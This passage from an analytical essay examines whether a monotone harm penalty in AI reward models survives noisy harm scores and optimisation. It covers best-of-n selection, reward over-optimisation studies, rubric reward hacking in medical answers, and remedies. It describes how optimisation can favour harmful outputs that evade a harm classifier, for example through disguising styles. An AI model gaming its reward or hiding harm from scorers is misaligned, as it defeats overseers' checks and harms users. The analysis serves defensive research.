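The figures also do not refute the harm rule. The rule can hold even if up to half of the raters choose against it, and raters sided with the consensus in 71% of the HH-RLHF cases. A majority could still oppose the consensus on some kinds of pair, but with only one label per pair, we cannot tell a majority from one careless rater. The reward models contradicted the consensus nearly as often as people did, so training on such labels does not by itself correct those disagreements.

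When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF raters most often prioritized rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful and protecting free speech, but no principle took priority every time. This fits Ross's view of duties with fixed directions and changing weights. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that such conflicts always require interpretation, because a principle like avoiding harm doesn't specify how to weigh it against other principles in borderline cases.

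A developer can learn more by returning the contradictory pairs to several raters and asking them to explain their choices. If the raters withdraw their choices, that supports the rule, though they may only be deferring to it. If they keep their choices and give a reason that applies to other cases, such as that the victim deserved the harm, the developer can add an exception. If the reason is contempt for the victim, the developer should keep the rule. More ratings cannot settle which reasons are good. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) makes the same distinction for groups, treating what each party prefers as a statistical question and how to combine the parties' interests as a normative choice.

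## Does the rule survive when harm is measured badly and the reward is optimised?

A reward formula can guarantee that reward never rises with the harm score. People want reward never to rise with harm itself, and the formula can't guarantee that when the score is wrong. If a classifier gives a working poison recipe a harm score of 0.2 and a rude joke 0.4, a reward that falls as the score rises ranks the recipe above the joke. No formula can prevent this for individual outputs, but the rule can still hold on average.

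### When the rule holds on average

Let h be the harm in an output, z its harm score and r(x, z) a reward that never rises with z. Suppose that greater harm shifts the whole distribution of scores upward, meaning that for any threshold t, the more harmful of two otherwise identical outputs is at least as likely to score above t. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) defines one variable as dominating another if the expected value of every increasing function is at least as high under the first as under the second. Hadar and Russell proved in 1969 that the two definitions are equivalent, and *Modularity Classes and Boundary Effects in Multivariate Stochastic Dominance* (2018) suggests that the easiest proof uses quantiles.

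Let Q(u) be the score below which a fraction u of the milder output's possible scores fall, and Q′(u) the same for the worse output. Draw one number u evenly from 0 to 1 and use it for both. Each output then gets a score with the right distribution, and dominance means that Q′(u) ≥ Q(u) for every u. Since r never rises with the score,

r(x, Q′(u)) ≤ r(x, Q(u)) for every u,

and averaging over u shows that the worse output has no higher an expected reward.

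The score can therefore be very noisy without breaking the rule on average. If the score equals the harm plus noise that doesn't depend on the harm, dominance holds however large the noise is.

A graver harm can have a higher average score and still earn more reward. Suppose a mild harm always scores 0.4, while a grave one scores 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%, when technical language hides it. The grave harm has the higher average score, 0.7. But a reward of 1 for scores below 0.3 and 0 for the rest gives the mild harm nothing and the grave one 0.3 on average. If dominance fails at any threshold, so that the grave harm is more likely than the mild one to score below it, a reward that drops only at that threshold will favour the grave harm.

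Developers who fit a monotone reward to ratings must infer in the other direction, from score to harm, and dominance doesn't justify that inference. Suppose half of all outputs have harm 0 and half have harm 1, and the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability. Harmless outputs then score −2 or 2, and harmful ones −1 or 3. Every output that scores −1 is harmful and every output that scores 2 is harmless, so accurate ratings rise between those scores and an isotonic fit would wrongly pool them. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) recounts Hwang and Stefanski's result that this can't happen if the noise is independent of the harm and both have densities whose logarithm is concave, as a normal density's is. A classifier that is usually close but occasionally far off can fail this condition.

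### How selection shrinks the penalty for harm

Expected reward describes a system that produces one output and keeps it. Optimisation instead searches for outputs with high rewards. The simplest form is best-of-n sampling, in which the system produces n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Suppose a classifier flags mild harm 20% of the time and serious harm 90% of the time, independently for each output. The reward is 1 for an unflagged output and 0 for a flagged one. The best of n outputs earns 1 unless the classifier flags all of them, so the expected reward is 1 − 0.2ⁿ for mild harm and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for serious harm. The last column adds a bonus of 0.3 to the reward for serious harm, assuming the more harmful answers are also more helpful.

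| Outputs sampled | Mild harm | Serious harm | Serious harm with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The rule survives with all else fixed, since without the bonus, serious harm never ranks above mild harm. This is because taking the best of n samples preserves stochastic dominance. But the penalty for serious harm shrinks from 0.70 to 0.19 at 16 samples, and a bonus that was too small to matter with fewer samples reverses the order from 12 samples onwards.

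In practice, a batch can contain both seriously and mildly harmful outputs. Suppose one output in ten is seriously harmful and the rest are mildly harmful. Selection helps at first, cutting the chance that the chosen output is seriously harmful from 10% with one sample to 4.4% with three. But an unflagged serious harm gets a reward of 1.3, which is more than any mild harm can get. If just one output in a hundred is an unflagged serious harm, the chance rises to 15% at 16 samples, 47% at 64 and 92% at 256.

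### Evidence of over-optimisation

Experiments with reward models show the same reversal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons. They then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation increased, the gold reward rose and then fell.

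They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for 16 samples. With d as its square root, the gold reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

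Noise alone need not cause the decline. If the true reward and the noise are independent and normal with equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward still adds half a point of true reward on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does even less damage, because it leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. A decline requires errors concentrated among the outputs with the highest rewards, as in the mixed batch above.

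Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, the true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Their abstract calls the rise and subsequent fall inevitable, but the theorem allows all four patterns.

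More preference data delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward reached grew roughly as the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Growth with log M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the experiment can't clearly separate the two laws, but it does rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

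### Rubrics: higher scores and worse answers

The gold models in these experiments are only stand-ins for people. Studies of rubric training get closer to measuring harm, because they compare a monotone reward with outside judgements of the answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with rewards from a weak or a strong judge, then checked the results with three leading models. In the medical run with the weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits, a share that rose to 65% by the end of training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

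The answers got worse even with the strong judge. The reference models preferred the trained model on 86% of the medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they judged without it. Completeness had improved by about one point on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out, although much of what makes an answer harmful is an error or something it should have left out.

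*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical advice. Training raised a model's score on case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before any training, adding a needless high-risk medical test to an answer changed the reward by +0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did, because no criterion mentioned such tests.

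Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that missing penalties caused the damage, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a critical one. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer earned credit only for meeting a whole group recovered about a third of the loss. This supports the weighted-sum explanation but doesn't rule out missing penalties, and the needless test is a clear case of a missing penalty. In both studies, meeting another desirable criterion never lowered the reward, so the shape restriction held throughout training even as the answers got worse.

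### Why a low average error is not enough

The accuracy results for isotonic regression concern the error averaged over a fixed set of points. An optimised model instead tends to produce the outputs with the highest estimated rewards, which are often overestimated. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good and their estimated rewards have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared error is 0.01, but the estimate for the highest-rated answer is too high by about 0.32.

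Errors on rare outputs can be much larger. Let D(y) be the share of answer y in the training data and ε the average absolute error of the reward on those data. Suppose the model picks ŷ, the answer with the highest estimated reward, while y* is truly the best. The model prefers ŷ only if errors make up for its lower true reward, so the loss is at most the error at ŷ plus the error at y*. Those two errors, weighted by D, add up to at most ε. Hence

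loss ≤ ε / (share of the rarest answer).

If one kind of answer makes up one in a million training examples, an average error of 0.001 puts no useful limit on the error for that kind of answer when the reward runs from 0 to 1. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a similar dependence on the outputs least covered by the training data holds for sequences of decisions. It also finds that similar problems persist when training penalises distance from the original model.

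In a blog post about the paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers are so rare in training data that a reward model could rate them highly with almost no effect on its average error. Collecting different data may not help, because if there are 100 separate styles of harmful answer, at least one must make up 1% or less of any data set. The reward model could be completely wrong about that style and still have an average error of only 0.01.

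This is a worst case that ordinary training may avoid. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that, for a simplified type of model, errors on outputs that the starting model almost never produces have a negligible effect over a limited period of training. For the effect to stay negligible, the starting probability of those outputs must shrink exponentially with training time. A rare harmful style is therefore more dangerous under long training, or when users deliberately ask for it.

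### What a built-in sign still guarantees

A direction that a reward model has learned from data can fail outside that data. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The model may infer that this holds at any length and reward answers far longer than anyone wants. They expect such failures to account for most of the decline in gold reward.

A built-in sign doesn't depend on training data coverage, so a higher harm score can't raise the reward even for an unusual answer, such as one full of cat emojis. Optimisation can still favour harmful answers by lowering the harm score without lowering the harm, by doing harm that the score doesn't cover, or by improving other scored qualities enough to outweigh the harm score.

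The guarantee is only as good as the score, though. If the scorer is itself a model trained on ordinary answers, Fluri and colleagues' argument applies fully, and the cat emojis may stop the scorer from detecting the harm. But developers can test a separate scorer directly by disguising answers they know to be harmful and checking whether the scores fall.

### Flat regions give no training signal

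Hard gates are not the only monotone rewards with flat regions, where training can't tell a slight harm from a grave one.

Nearly flat regions are a problem too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward varies little among the answers a model is likely to give, even if the reward ranks every pair correctly. The paper's lower bound on training time scales inversely with the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. In this analysis, training on a perfectly accurate reward can raise the true reward more slowly than training on a very inaccurate one with more variance.

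*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an extreme case in which an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion. In about two thirds of the sampled groups, all eight answers then received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. A pass rate of 5% would be enough to cause this, since all eight answers would fail 66% of the time.

How much a flat region in the reward matters depends on how the model behaves when training starts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that answers with below-average reward for the current model generally lose probability, so errors in how low their rewards are do little damage. Giving all grave harms the same reward of zero is therefore mostly harmless if the model usually behaves well, but it is a serious obstacle if the model produces only gravely harmful answers on some prompts, because all its answers then get the same reward. A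 small slope would break the ties, but some training methods divide each group's rewards by their spread. When the harm scores in a group are close together, this magnifies errors in the scores as much as real differences in harm.

### Remedies

More accurate scores help most directly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as often as the weak one. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. That could add a missing penalty, which a better judge would not do.

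Repeated measurement helps if the errors are independent. In the best-of-16 example, suppose three independent classifiers vote on each output. The majority misses serious harm 2.8% of the time instead of 10%, and the best of 16 seriously harmful outputs has an expected reward of 0.37, or 0.67 with the bonus. The order is right again, although the order reverses again at 43 samples. If the classifiers all miss the same outputs, voting changes nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, for example giving credit when an answer met only half of a criterion. This is a reason to doubt that the judges' errors are independent, although it doesn't prove that they failed on the same answers.

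Bounding the reward limits the effect of an extreme score. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract the reward of a reference answer from that of the model's answer. They then pass the difference through σ, the function used in the Bradley-Terry model, whose output levels off at 0 and 1. They trained a two-billion-parameter model this way and compared its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

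| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
| From several reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest seen | 67.0% |
| Passed through σ | 70.8% |

The failure of clipping shows that bounding the reward isn't enough. Fu and colleagues argue that the reward should also rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Bounding the total reward with σ doesn't change which output best-of-n sampling selects, because σ is strictly increasing and so keeps the outputs in the same order. Bounding the helpfulness bonus does change the selection. At 16 samples, a bonus below 0.18 could not have reversed the order, and at 64 samples the limit would be about 0.001.

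Developers can also limit the optimisation itself. Khalaf and colleagues choose the number of samples at which the true reward peaks, which requires some trustworthy measurements of it. A penalty on KL divergence is less precise. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the penalty restored the quality of the medical advice only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

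Another option is to retrain the reward model on new outputs as training proceeds, so that people rate the unusual answers that optimisation has found. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.
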